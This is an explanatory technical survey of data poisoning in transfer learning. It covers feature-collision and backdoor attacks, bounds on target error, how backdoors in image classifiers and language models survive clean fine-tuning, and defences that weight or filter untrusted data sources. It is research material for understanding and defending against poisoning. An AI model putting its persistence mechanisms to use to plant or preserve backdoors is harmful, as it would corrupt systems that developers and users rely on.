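# Data poisoning attacks on transfer learning: how corrupted source data affects models adapted to new tasks

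## Transfer learning, poisoned source data and how harm is measured

In transfer learning, a machine-learning model first trains on a large dataset, the source data, and a developer then adapts it to another task, the target task, for which only a small dataset exists. In a data poisoning attack, someone adds or alters training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Researchers who study poisoning in transfer learning want to know what an attacker can do to the adapted model by corrupting only the source data.

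A team might want software to recognise traffic signs in a country where nobody has built a large collection of sign photographs. The team could photograph and label 500 signs, but training a deep network on these alone would probably give a poor classifier, because the network has enough adjustable weights to memorise 500 pictures without learning anything that applies to new ones. A neighbouring country has a public collection of one million labelled photographs. Its sign designs differ, but both countries use red borders, triangles, arrows and numerals, so a network that has learned to recognise these from the million photographs has much less to learn from the 500.

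Labels account for much of the expense of building a dataset. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) cites an estimate that ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, cost several million dollars to collect. Many developers therefore do without labels in the first step of training. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how practitioners on limited budgets take a network that has learned general features from cheap unlabelled images, and train only a small addition to it on their own labelled data. This saves money but weakens security, because, as Carlini points out, having people review the unlabelled data would defeat the purpose of using it.

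### Forms of adaptation

In an image classifier of this kind, an encoder φ turns a picture x into a vector of features φ(x), and a classifier h turns those features into a label. The forms of adaptation differ in which of these two parts the target data can change, and this affects how much of the source data's corruption can survive.

Linear probing freezes the encoder φ and trains only a linear classifier h on its outputs. The traffic-sign team would run its 500 photographs through φ and fit h to the resulting feature vectors. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) call this arrangement common in industry where large labelled datasets are unavailable. Any corruption that the source data left in φ stays there, but it does harm only if h relies on the affected features.

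Fine-tuning continues training some or all of the model's weights on the target data, usually including weights in the encoder. It can therefore weaken or overwrite what the model learned from the source data. But 500 ordinary photographs may contain nothing that sets off the corrupted behaviour, in which case the training loss does little to penalise that behaviour directly.

Papers use the names for these settings inconsistently. Lu and colleagues use "fine-tuning" for training only a linear classifier on the same images that trained the encoder. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning research, also use the word for a setting in which the encoder stays fixed. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, call linear probing "linear transfer learning" and fine-tuning of the whole network "end-to-end transfer learning". To compare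 two results, a reader has to check which weights were updated.

Unsupervised domain adaptation suits a team that has photographs from the target country but no labels for them. The model trains on the labelled source images and the unlabelled target images together. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, write the usual objective as a sum that training tries to make small:

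error on the source data + distance between the source features and the target features.

The reasoning is that if the two sets of images look alike to the classifier, a rule that works on one should work on the other. But neither term contains a target label, so a model could match the target country's "no entry" signs with the source country's "stop" signs and still score well on both. This method also uses the source data, including any poison, during adaptation, whereas linear probing and fine-tuning normally stop using the source data once adaptation begins.

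Large language models follow the same two-step pattern at a different scale, with pre-training text as the source data and post-training as the adaptation. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) used two common post-training stages: supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, and direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the better of two answers. Many developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

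### What the attacker controls, knows and wants

Cinà and colleagues describe a poisoning attacker by capability, knowledge and goal, and the scheme carries over to source data with small changes.

The weakest attacker controls only a share of the source data. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can insert documents amounting to 0.1% of the pre-training text, or one billion tokens in every trillion. The documents appear at random positions, and the attacker controls neither the order of training nor post-training. In the traffic-sign case, this attacker would be someone who uploads pictures to the public collection. A stronger attacker controls an entire source dataset, for example as its publisher. The strongest trains the source model and hands over the finished weights. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*,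 call this model poisoning and distinguish it from data poisoning, because the attacker can change the training procedure as well as the data. A successful attack of this kind does not show that poisoned data alone would have worked.

Clean-label poison has labels that look correct to a human checker, so it can pass through a labelling process that the attacker does not control. But the attack then has to work through the content of the images.

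NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing, and grey-box attackers, who fall in between. White-box tests are useful for showing the worst case, whether or not they are realistic. For an attacker who poisons source data, the important unknown is the target task. Somebody who poisons the neighbouring country's signs may not know that a second team will reuse the model, which signs it will need to recognise or how the team will adapt it. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker close to this extreme, who doesn't know the model's architecture, its tokenizer or the format that post-training will give to conversations. Mehra and colleagues assume more knowledge in some of their attacks, which place wrongly labelled images from the target domain in the source set.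 The attacker must therefore know the target domain and have images from it.

Poisoning attacks differ in their goals. An availability attack lowers overall accuracy on the target task, so that the adapted classifier confuses signs of every sort. A targeted attack causes errors only on chosen inputs, such as one particular sign at one junction, without altering those inputs. A backdoor attack makes the model misbehave whenever an input contains a certain feature, called the trigger, such as the stickers on stop signs in the 2017 BadNets experiment. NIST notes that a backdoor attacker must control both the training data and the input at the time of use. Availability attacks are the easiest to notice because they show up in ordinary accuracy tests, while a competent backdoor does not.

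These categories come from work on classifiers and fit language models less well. Zhang and colleagues tested an attack, which they call denial of service, that makes a model produce gibberish. The name sounds like an availability attack, but this is a backdoor because the gibberish appears only when the prompt contains the trigger. Another of their attacks makes the model prefer one product to a rival whenever a user asks for a comparison. It needs no trigger and affects every user who asks, so it is closest to a targeted attack, although its "chosen inputs" are a whole topic.

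### Attacks that poison the target data instead

In much of the literature on "poisoning transfer learning", the source model is clean, and the attacker instead poisons the small dataset that the developer uses for adaptation.

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known case, feature collision. The attacker picks a test image for the model to misclassify, such as a fish to be classified as a dog, and then alters a picture of a dog very slightly. People still see a dog, but the encoder gives the picture almost the same features as the fish. A labeller correctly marks the altered picture "dog". When the classifier trains on it, the boundary between the classes shifts to put those features on the dog side, so the model classifies the fish as a dog too.

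Shafahi and colleagues took a pre-trained network and trained only its last layer on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, plus one poisoned picture. They repeated the attack 1,099 times, with a different target image each time, and it always succeeded. Overall accuracy fell by 0.2% on average, from 99.5%. They caution against generalising from this result because the last layer had 2,048 weights to fit only 1,801 pictures, so it was bound to fit all of them, including the poisoned one. Attacks were much harder when all the layers could change, reaching up to 60% success with about 50 poisoned images.

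Later work relaxed the need to know the encoder. Zhu and colleagues surround the target with several poisoned images in feature space, and report success rates above 50% after poisoning 1% of the victim's training set. Aghakhani and colleagues aim to put the target at the centre of such a group, which raised success by a further 26.75% on average when the victim fine-tuned the whole network. Their attacker knows which data trained the encoder and uses them, without altering them, to build stand-in models for preparing the poison.

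Lu and colleagues test whether availability attacks can damage the target task when the encoder is fixed and trustworthy. With poison equal to 3% of the clean training set, accuracy fell by 39.35% when the target dataset differed from the source dataset, and by 29.54% when the two were the same. These poisoned images looked like nonsense, and when they were required to resemble normal pictures, the same method reduced accuracy by only 4.40% and 2.50%, respectively. The conclusion that transfer learning is the more vulnerable case refers to poison in the target set, which is easy to miss out of context.

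None of these results directly measures what poisoned source data can do. Poison in the target set is present during the last round of training and can affect the final classifier directly. Poison in the source set has to change the encoder in a way that survives training on clean target data and still affects a task the attacker may not have foreseen. A successful attack on a target set of 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish is therefore no evidence that poisoning a similar share of a million-image source set would do comparable damage, and a failed attack on a target set would not show that source data are safe.

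The stages also differ in who can tamper with their data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) both stress that outsiders can reach pre-training data by putting text on the web, while poisoning a later stage takes access that ordinary web users lack. Zhang and colleagues add that companies often check their post-training data by hand. The difference is smaller for images, because outsiders can also poison a small target set collected from the web. Shafahi and colleagues imagine an attacker who leaves poisoned pictures online for a developer's scraper to collect. The traffic-sign team took its own 500 photographs, so it is less exposed to this attack than most.

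### Measures of harm

Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary inputs that nobody has tampered with. The harm from an availability attack is the drop in clean accuracy on the target task. A targeted or backdoor attacker wants clean accuracy to stay the same, since a visible drop would reveal the attack. A poisoned source model may do well on the source country's signs and badly on the target country's, so a clean accuracy figure is of little use unless the reader knows which task it refers to.

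Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Fendley and colleagues define it as the mean of a success function F, which scores each attacked input from 0 to 1. If the attacker wants a stop sign read as a speed limit, F is 1 only for that answer. If any mistake will do, F is 1 for every wrong label, so the same model gets a higher score. The criteria are looser for language models. Zhang and colleagues count a reply as gibberish when a second model assigns its words a low enough probability, and they score their product-preference attack by comparing the probabilities of two prepared answers. A success rate of 100% can also mean different things. For Shafahi and colleagues it covers 1,099 separately trained classifiers with one target each, while for a backdoor it usually covers all the triggered inputs given to a single model.

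Persistence is how much of an attack's effect remains after adaptation on clean data, and it is the central measure for poisoned source data. Researchers compute it in different ways. Fendley and colleagues use the attack success rate after the model has changed through fine-tuning, a defence or a move to a new task. Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after post-training, compared with a model that never saw the poison. Suppose a backdoor works on 90% of triggered inputs before adaptation and 45% afterwards, and a clean model makes the same error 5% of the time at both points. Persistence is 45% by the first definition, while the second only classes the attack as persistent. A third calculation subtracts the clean model's 5% from both rates, which gives 40/85, or about 47% of the original effect. Researchers have studied persistence against defences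 more often than persistence through adaptation. Of the 65 papers on poisoning language models that Fendley and colleagues reviewed, 35 dealt with defences, 23 with fine-tuning and 20 with a change of task.

The poisoning rate is perhaps the most misleading measure, despite its apparent simplicity, because authors do not always use the same denominator. Fendley and colleagues divide the number of poisoned items by the size of the whole training set, while Lu and colleagues divide by the number of clean items only, which allows rates above 100%. The two methods give nearly the same result at low rates. The choice of dataset is a larger problem.

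| Poison added | Clean dataset | Relative to clean data | Share of combined data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 images | 1,000,000 source images | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 images | 500 target images | 200% | 66.7% |
| 5 images | 500 target images | 1% | 1% |
| 1 image (Shafahi and colleagues) | 1,800 target images | 0.06% | 0.06% |

A thousand poisoned traffic signs would be a tiny fraction of the source collection but would outnumber the clean images in the target set. Similar percentages can also represent very different amounts of data. The single picture that Shafahi and colleagues added was 0.06% of its dataset, not far below the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues allow their attacker. In their 100-billion-token training runs, that 0.1% amounts to 100 million tokens.

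Poisoning percentages can mislead when they refer to datasets of different sizes. Carlini's attack on semi-supervised learning, a method related to transfer learning that trains on a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one at the same time, needs poison in 0.1% of the unlabelled data. He contrasts this with the 1% of a labelled dataset that comparable clean-label attacks require. But against a team with a million unlabelled images and 500 labelled ones, his attack would need 1,000 poisoned images, while a clean-label attack would need five.

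## What theory says about one corrupted source

Suppose first that the traffic-sign team uses its model only in the country that supplied the million photographs. Training and test images then come from the same distribution, and an attacker who adds a little poison can't do much to average accuracy. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Poisoning against Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, a workshop paper, prove a version of this. They describe the poisoned training data as a mixture:

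P_poisoned = (P_clean + ρQ) / (1 + ρ)

Here Q is the distribution of the poison, and ρ is the amount of poison relative to the clean data. For any two fixed classifiers, the disagreement rate on clean data exceeds the rate on the poisoned mixture by at most ρ. Clean data make up 1/(1 + ρ) of the mixture, so the disagreement rate on the mixture is at least 1/(1 + ρ) times the rate on clean data.

The theorem compares classifiers and does not involve labels, but one more step bounds the damage from mislabelled poison. If every poisoned label is wrong, the true labelling rule has an error of ρ/(1 + ρ) on the mixture, since it is right on all the clean data and wrong on all the poison. A classifier flexible enough to do at least as well on the mixture has an error of at most ρ on clean data. A thousand poisoned images among a million clean ones could therefore lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage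 points. In the workshop paper's test on images of digits, poison equal to 10% of a labelled training set lowered accuracy by roughly 3%.

This reassurance applies to an ideal learner that has unlimited data and minimises its number of errors. Real training minimises a smooth loss, which a few extreme points can dominate in a simple model such as logistic regression. Mehra and colleagues note that poisoning works very well against such models. The bound also concerns average error over ordinary inputs, so a model with an error rate of 0.1% could still misread one sign at one junction every time. The theorem does not cover inputs that carry a trigger if such inputs never occur in clean data.

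### When source and target differ

The argument fails for transfer learning because it relies on test inputs being common in the training data. If no target image is more than C times as common on the target country's roads as in the poisoned source set, two classifiers disagree on target data at most C times as often as on the poisoned source data. When the clean source images and the target images come from the same distribution, C is only 1 + ρ. But if C is 1,000, a disagreement of 0.1% on the poisoned source data allows complete disagreement on the target data. If some target images never occur in the source data, no finite C exists.

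Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, take another approach and bound the target error by a sum of three terms:

target error ≤ source error + distance between the domains + labelling mismatch

The bound holds for raw inputs and for the features z = φ(x) that an encoder produces. The feature form is more useful here. The terms below are for a task with two classes, such as "stop" and everything else.

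- The source error e_S(h) and target error e_T(h) are the error rates of a classifier h on the features of source and target images.
- The distance D is ½∫|p_S(z) − p_T(z)|dz, where p_S and p_T are the densities of the source and target features. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.
- The labelling function f_S(z) is the share of source images with features z that are stop signs, and f_T(z) is the same for target images. The mismatch M is the average of |f_S(z) − f_T(z)|.

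Ben-David and colleagues expected the mismatch to be small in practice, so they concentrated on measuring the distance. Their example was a spam filter adapted from one user to another, since people generally agree about what counts as spam. This is reasonable for clean data, but an attacker who can influence the encoder may be able to make the mismatch large. More source data would not help much either. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) states the bound with an extra term for the finite sample, and only that term shrinks as the source dataset grows.

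An upper bound on the error cannot prove that adaptation will fail, since the true error may lie far below it. In *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, Mehra and colleagues therefore prove a lower bound. The proof uses little more than the triangle inequality, which here means that the difference between two labelling rules is no larger than the sum of their differences from a third. Let e_T(a, b) be the average difference between rules a and b over the target features, and e_S(a, b) the same average over the source features.

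1. By the triangle inequality, M = e_T(f_S, f_T) ≤ e_T(f_S, h) + e_T(h, f_T). The last term is the target error.
2. The term e_T(f_S, h) is an average of numbers between 0 and 1. Averaging over source features instead of target features changes it by at most D, so e_T(f_S, h) ≤ e_S(f_S, h) + D, which is the source error plus D.
3. Together these give M ≤ e_S(h) + D + e_T(h), or e_T(h) ≥ M − e_S(h) − D.

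Starting the same steps from e_T(h, f_T) gives the upper bound, so the target error is within e_S(h) + D of the mismatch. Both bounds also hold if M is averaged over source features, and the theorem uses whichever average gives the larger lower bound.

The paper prints D without the factor of ½, which leaves the theorem true but weaker than it could be. The factor matters for a corollary that replaces D with √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The corollary relies on Pinsker's inequality, which holds only for the version of D with the ½.

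Two outcomes that look the same during training can have very different target errors:

| Outcome | Source error | Distance | Mismatch | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes matched correctly | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | at most 0.10 |
| Classes matched wrongly | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.83 to 0.97 |

A developer who has no target labels can estimate the source error and, with difficulty, the distance, but not the mismatch. Ben-David and colleagues note that finite samples do not give an accurate estimate of the distance for arbitrary distributions, so they replace it with a measure based on how well a classifier can tell source inputs from target inputs. If such a classifier is right 80% of the time on a balanced test, D is at least 0.6, and the two bounds are too far apart to be of much use. If the classifier fails to separate the domains, D could still be large, because a better classifier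 might succeed.

A few target labels would expose a failure as large as the one in the table. If the team labelled 20 randomly chosen target photographs, it should expect the model to make about 17 or more errors in the bad case and no more than two in the good one. The danger described by the lower bound is therefore greatest for developers who adapt a model without checking it on any labelled target data.

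### Favourable, unfavourable and ambiguous data

Training can create a labelling mismatch. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which every input is a single number. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are positive. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are positive. One simple rule, "positive between −½ and 1½", classifies every input correctly.

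If the encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both sets of features are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the distance between their distributions is zero. But the positive class lies above ½ in the source and below ½ in the target. Any classifier's prediction for a given feature is therefore wrong in exactly one of the two domains. Its source and target errors always add up to 1, so reducing the source error increases the target error by the same amount.

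Zhao and colleagues also prove a general lower bound, which applies when the classes occur in different proportions in the two domains. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) uses this bound to show that a method which aligns the features perfectly and makes no source errors must make target errors. The bound is of limited use for studying poison, because a small amount of poison hardly changes the class proportions. In the example above, half the inputs are positive in both domains, so a bound based on class proportions gives no information about the target error. The mismatch is 1, however, and the bound of Mehra and colleagues correctly gives a target error of 1.

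Mehra and colleagues construct three cases with clusters of points in a plane. An encoder projects the points onto a line, and the objective is the usual sum of source error and distance.

In the favourable case, points in the upper half of the plane are positive in both domains. Projecting onto the vertical axis separates the source classes and aligns the two domains, and the target error is zero. The unfavourable case has the same points and source labels, but the target labels are reversed. Since training never uses target labels, it produces the same projection and classifier, and every target prediction is wrong. No method could distinguish the two cases using the data available to it. A wrong assumption about how the domains correspond causes this failure, even without an attacker.

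In the ambiguous case, which is the one that matters for poisoning, the source clusters sit one above the other and the target clusters sit side by side. The source error is lowest for a vertical projection, but the distance term is lowest for a diagonal one, whether it leans left or right. Two mirror-image projections therefore achieve the same optimal training objective, and chance determines which one training finds. One matches the classes correctly, but the other mismatches them and, in the numerical version of the example, misclassifies about a third of the target points.

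An attacker can break this tie by adding a small number of mislabelled target images to the source set. A representation that matches the classes correctly tends to predict something other than the false labels, which raises its training loss, while one that matches the classes wrongly fits the poison well. A rough calculation that ignores any change in the distance term shows how much poison this takes. Let Δ be how much worse the wrong matching does on clean data, δ how much better it does on the poison, and ρ the amount of poison relative to the clean source data. The wrong matching has the lower objective once ρδ > Δ. In a perfect tie Δ is zero, so any amount of poison is enough. If Δ is 0.01 and δ is 0.5, the attacker needs ρ above 0.02.

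The calculation explains the mechanism but does not predict a threshold, because real datasets rarely contain exact ties and training a deep network does not reliably minimize the objective. The lower bound does not give a threshold either, because it does not include ρ. It shows that a large mismatch guarantees a large target error, but whether a given amount of poison can produce that mismatch must be tested experimentally. Experiments by Mehra and colleagues suggest that it can, with target accuracy falling almost to zero in some cases.

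With target labels, the team can train a linear probe to fit f_T directly, so disagreement between f_S and f_T no longer forces any errors. Errors can still arise from information the encoder has lost. If φ gives identical features to "stop" and "no entry" signs, and the two are equally common, any classifier on the frozen features will get half of them wrong. Fine-tuning might separate them again. An availability attacker who expects labelled adaptation therefore has to damage the encoder, while a backdoor attacker only needs the response to the trigger to survive.

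### Why clean adaptation can leave a backdoor in place

Suppose a linear model scores an image x as w·x, where the weights w come from source training, and classifies any sign with a positive score as a speed limit sign. A trigger with strength α adds αv to the image, where v is a unit vector, and this adds α(w·v) to the score. If an ordinary stop sign scores −3 and the trigger adds 5, the triggered sign scores 2 and the model classifies it as a speed limit sign.

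Each step of gradient descent on the target data changes the weights by

Δw = −η Σ ℓ′ᵢxᵢ

where η is the learning rate, xᵢ is the i-th target input and ℓ′ᵢ is a number that gives the slope of the loss at that input's score. Every update is a weighted sum of target inputs, which means that it stays in their span. If v is at right angles to all of them, then Δw·v = 0. The trigger will still add 5 to the score however long the team trains.

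The attack can still fail. If adaptation lowers the ordinary stop sign's score from −3 to −6, the triggered sign scores −1 and the model classifies it correctly. So the attack success rate may fall even if the weight along the trigger direction stays the same.

Weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, does reduce the weight along the trigger direction. With the learning rate and decay both set to 0.01, each step multiplies that weight by 0.9999. About 90% of it remains after 1,000 steps, and halving it takes about 6,900.

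Exact right angles are a special case, and a small overlap with the target inputs need not remove the weight quickly. Take squared-error loss and a trigger direction along which the target inputs vary independently of all other directions. Let s² be the mean squared value of the inputs along it. Each step then removes a fraction ηs² of the excess weight, meaning the part that the target data would not have produced themselves. With a learning rate of 0.01 and no weight decay, the effect of 1,000 steps is:

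| Mean squared value along the trigger direction | Excess weight left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.004% |

A small target dataset barely constrains the model along many directions in input space. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the input space has that many dimensions, but the team's 500 photographs span at most 500. This does not prove that a sticker falls outside that span, because a sticker is not a random direction.

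Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, give related results on how poison initially shapes a linear model. In high dimensions, a randomly chosen trigger is nearly perpendicular to the direction that separates the classes, and they argue that ordinary patch triggers usually are too. They also find that an attack of fixed strength works best along the direction in which the data vary least, because the clean data there do little to counteract it. They prove this for squared-error loss and observe the same pattern in a small deep network trained on two classes of images. Their theory has no adaptation stage, but if the target data also vary little along that direction, the table above implies that clean adaptation will be slow to correct the poison's effect.

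*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can install a backdoor with limited effect on the ordinary task. It cites an earlier finding that the gradients of the backdoor task and the ordinary task tend to be orthogonal, and that this is a key characteristic of backdoors.

In linear probing, however, the span argument can work against the attacker. If the new classifier's weights start at zero, they stay in the span of the target features. A trigger that moves features only at right angles to that span therefore does not change the classifier's output, even though the backdoor remains intact in the encoder.

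### Where deep networks depart from the linear account

*Privacy Backdoors* (2024) notes that the gradient of a weight in a linear unit depends on the unit's input and the gradient passed back from later layers. For the first fully connected layer of a deep network, the input is the image itself, so plain gradient descent does not change that layer's response to a direction at right angles to every target image. This is not guaranteed for later layers, because their inputs change as earlier layers change, and they may learn to use the first layer's response differently. The argument fails even for the first layer under Adam, a widely used optimiser, because Adam rescales the update for each weight separately.

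Orthogonal directions also become scarce inside a network as the data grow. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes a defence against malicious fine-tuning that looks for directions orthogonal to the model's activations on a set of harmful examples. With more examples, the activations tend to fill the whole space and leave no such direction, so the method instead uses directions in which they are small. A backdoor would face the same difficulty. If an encoder produces 2,048 features, 500 photographs must leave some orthogonal directions, but 5,000 may leave none.

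Nonlinear networks can also preserve a backdoor in a way that a linear model cannot. Many networks use rectified units, which output zero unless their input is positive. If a unit responds to the trigger but outputs zero on every target image, its incoming and outgoing weights get zero gradient, and only weight decay changes them. This happens even if the trigger isn't orthogonal to the target images, although later layers can still change.

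*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) estimates a trigger's direction inside a deep network by subtracting the average features of clean images from the average features of the same images with the trigger. The estimate is specific to one model and must be recomputed when the model changes. Adapting a deep network can therefore move the trigger direction v, which was fixed in the linear account.

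A more general account compares gradients and does not require a linear model. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, define a backdoor loss that is low when the model reliably gives the attacker's response to the trigger. For one small step of clean training,

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η(G_bd · G_cl)

where G_bd is the gradient of the backdoor loss and G_cl is the gradient of the clean loss. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, clean training strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, clean training weakens it, and if they are at right angles, there is no change to first order. The starting loss matters as well, since a backdoor that begins with a stronger response has more to lose before it fails.

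In three language models, Zhan and colleagues found that the gradients of an ordinary backdoor and of clean training pointed in partly opposite directions, so clean training at first worked against the backdoor. These measurements do not support orthogonality as a general rule. Clean training weakened the attack considerably in all three models but did not remove it. The attacker in this study supplied the model's weights. The formula describes only a single small step, after which the gradients can change direction, and Zhan and colleagues do not claim that the formula predicts a full training run or the effect of reinforcement learning.

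Two other papers derive bounds for the case where the gradients are aligned. *BadCLIP++* (2026), which studies models that link images with text, concludes that one step of clean fine-tuning does not reduce attack success if the learning rate is small enough. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) bounds the backdoor loss after fine-tuning that preserves or improves performance on clean prompts. Both papers study attacks designed to persist, so the attacker has to achieve the alignment. Neither result implies that poison scattered through a source dataset will produce it by accident.

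Analyses of linear models may also underestimate how easily source training installs a backdoor. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) compares a linear classifier with a single neuron that can also learn a quadratic feature, and derives how strong a trigger must be for an attack to succeed when a fraction π of one class is poisoned. As π shrinks, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2) in the linear model, so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. With the quadratic feature it grows as π^(−1/4), so the trigger needs to be only about 3.2 times as strong, because the neuron learns to detect it. Accuracy on clean inputs barely changes in either model.

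The exact result assumes Gaussian data and a feature already aligned with the trigger. Seddik and Seddik also trained networks on three standard image datasets, and at every poisoning rate, attacks succeeded with weaker triggers on the networks that learned features. Training and test data came from the same distribution throughout, with no adaptation in between, so it remains unknown whether a detector learned this way would survive training on clean target data.

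## What theory says about several sources, some of them corrupted

Suppose three neighbouring countries each publish a collection of sign photographs, and an attacker has tampered with one of them. The traffic-sign team can look for the bad collection by comparing each one with the team's own 500 trusted photographs, or by comparing the collections with one another.

Estimating a mean is a much simpler problem that shows how useful a small trusted sample can be. Suppose the team has 25 target points with a standard deviation of 1, so their mean has a standard error of 1/√25 = 0.2. Three sources supply 10,000 points each, with the same standard deviation. If all three sources have the same mean as the target, pooling all the points reduces the standard error to about 0.006.

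If the attacker shifts one source by 3, the pooled mean moves by 3 × 10,000/30,025, or about 1, which is five times the standard error of the target points alone. A simple defence is to reject any source whose mean is more than 0.6, or three standard errors, from the target mean. The source shifted by 3 will almost never pass, while a clean source passes 99.7% of the time. But an attacker who expects this test can choose a smaller shift:

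| Shift of one source | Chance that it passes | Bias of the pooled mean if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | almost 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 98% | 0.07 |

A bias of 0.17 is slightly smaller than the typical error of the 25 target points alone. The team is therefore no worse off for using the sources, but it has lost nearly all the benefit of 30,000 extra points, and the attacker has chosen the direction of the error. If the attacker shifts two of the three sources by 0.5 and both pass, the bias is 0.33, and the team would have done better with the target data alone. Larger sources would not help, because the uncertainty comes from the target mean, but more target data would. With 100 target points, the cut-off falls to 0.3, and a source shifted by 0.5 passes only about 2% of the time.

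### Weighting sources by discrepancy

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, replace the decision to accept or reject a source with a weight. The learner minimises

weighted loss = Σ αᵢ × (average loss on source i)

where the weights αᵢ are at least zero and add up to 1. The trusted sample can be one of the sources.

To choose the weights, the learner first measures the discrepancy dᵢ between source i and the trusted sample. This is the largest difference, over all classifiers the learner could choose, between a classifier's average loss on the source and its average loss on the trusted sample. Because the loss depends on labels, the discrepancy can reveal labelling mismatches that unsupervised domain adaptation cannot detect. For example, if a source has the labels of "stop" and "no entry" signs swapped, a classifier that labels the team's own photographs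 correctly will be wrong on those source images, so the discrepancy will be large.

Checking every classifier one by one is impossible, but with two classes the learner can instead flip all the labels in the source and train one classifier on the flipped source and the trusted sample together. A classifier that does well on both is mostly right on the trusted sample and mostly wrong on the source as originally labelled, so the gap between its error rates on the two is large. Konstantinov and Lampert solve this training problem approximately.

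They prove that, for given weights and with probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting classifier satisfies

target loss ≤ best possible target loss + 4ΣαᵢRᵢ + 2Σαᵢdᵢ + 6M√(log(4/δ)/2) × √(Σαᵢ²/nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of items in source i, M is the largest possible loss, and "best possible" means the best classifier of the type the learner is using. The Rademacher complexity Rᵢ measures how well classifiers of that type can fit random noise on a sample from source i. The bound uses the true discrepancies, meaning their values with unlimited data.

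The method picks the weights that minimise

Σαᵢdᵢ + λ√(Σαᵢ²/nᵢ)

with each dᵢ estimated from the data. The discrepancy part favours sources that resemble the trusted sample, and the part multiplied by λ favours spreading the weight over as much data as possible. If λ is very large, every item counts equally, as if the team had merged the sources. If λ is close to zero, all the weight goes to the closest source, which is the trusted sample itself if the learner has included it. Konstantinov and Lampert choose λ by cross-validation on the trusted sample. They leave out the complexity terms because they expect these to be similar for all sources. That is reasonable when the sources are of similar size, as in their experiments, but less so for a million photographs and 500.

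In the mean example, the distance between two means can stand in for the discrepancy. Suppose λ is 2 and the 25 target points happen to average 0.2 too low or too high. The two clean sources then get about 49% of the weight each, the target points get 2%, and the third source gets nothing, whether its shift is 3 or 0.5. So the weighting can remove a source shifted by 0.5, which the 0.6 cut-off would often let through. But if the target points average 0.3 too high, the source shifted by 0.5 is closer to them than the clean sources are, and it gets almost all the weight. It is the closest of the three sources to the target points in about 11% of samples.

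Konstantinov and Lampert tested the method on pictures of animals, where the task was to recognise attributes such as "black". They split 30,000 images into 60 groups of 500, trusted one group and corrupted some or all of the other 59. They tested 85 attributes with six kinds of corruption, including shuffled labels, blurring and swapped colour channels, for a total of 510 combinations. When 50 of the 59 sources were corrupt, the method did significantly better than merging all the data in 468 combinations and significantly better than using the trusted group alone in 442. It was never significantly worse than either. When all 59 were corrupt, it matched the trusted group alone in every combination.

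The gains were smaller on Amazon reviews, where the sources were untampered reviews of other products. The method's average error rate across 957 products was 28.9%, compared with 30.1% using 100 trusted reviews alone and 31.2% using all the data merged. These results are good evidence that the method can handle careless or irrelevant sources, but weaker evidence that it can handle attackers, because none of the six corruptions was designed to keep the discrepancy small.

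### Comparing sources with one another

The learner doesn't need a trusted sample if most of the sources are clean and come from the target distribution. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues study K sources with n items each, all originally drawn from the same distribution, in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (2020). An attacker who knows every dataset, the true distribution and the learning algorithm replaces the data in a fraction q of the sources with anything. In the 2019 paper, the attacker could only change the distribution that a source samples from, and the method had no guarantee for finite samples.

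Their learner computes the discrepancy between every pair of sources, keeps each source that is close to at least half of the others, and trains on the sources it keeps. Clean sources pass because they are in the majority and are all close to one another. Any corrupted source that passes must be close to at least one clean source, so it can do little harm.

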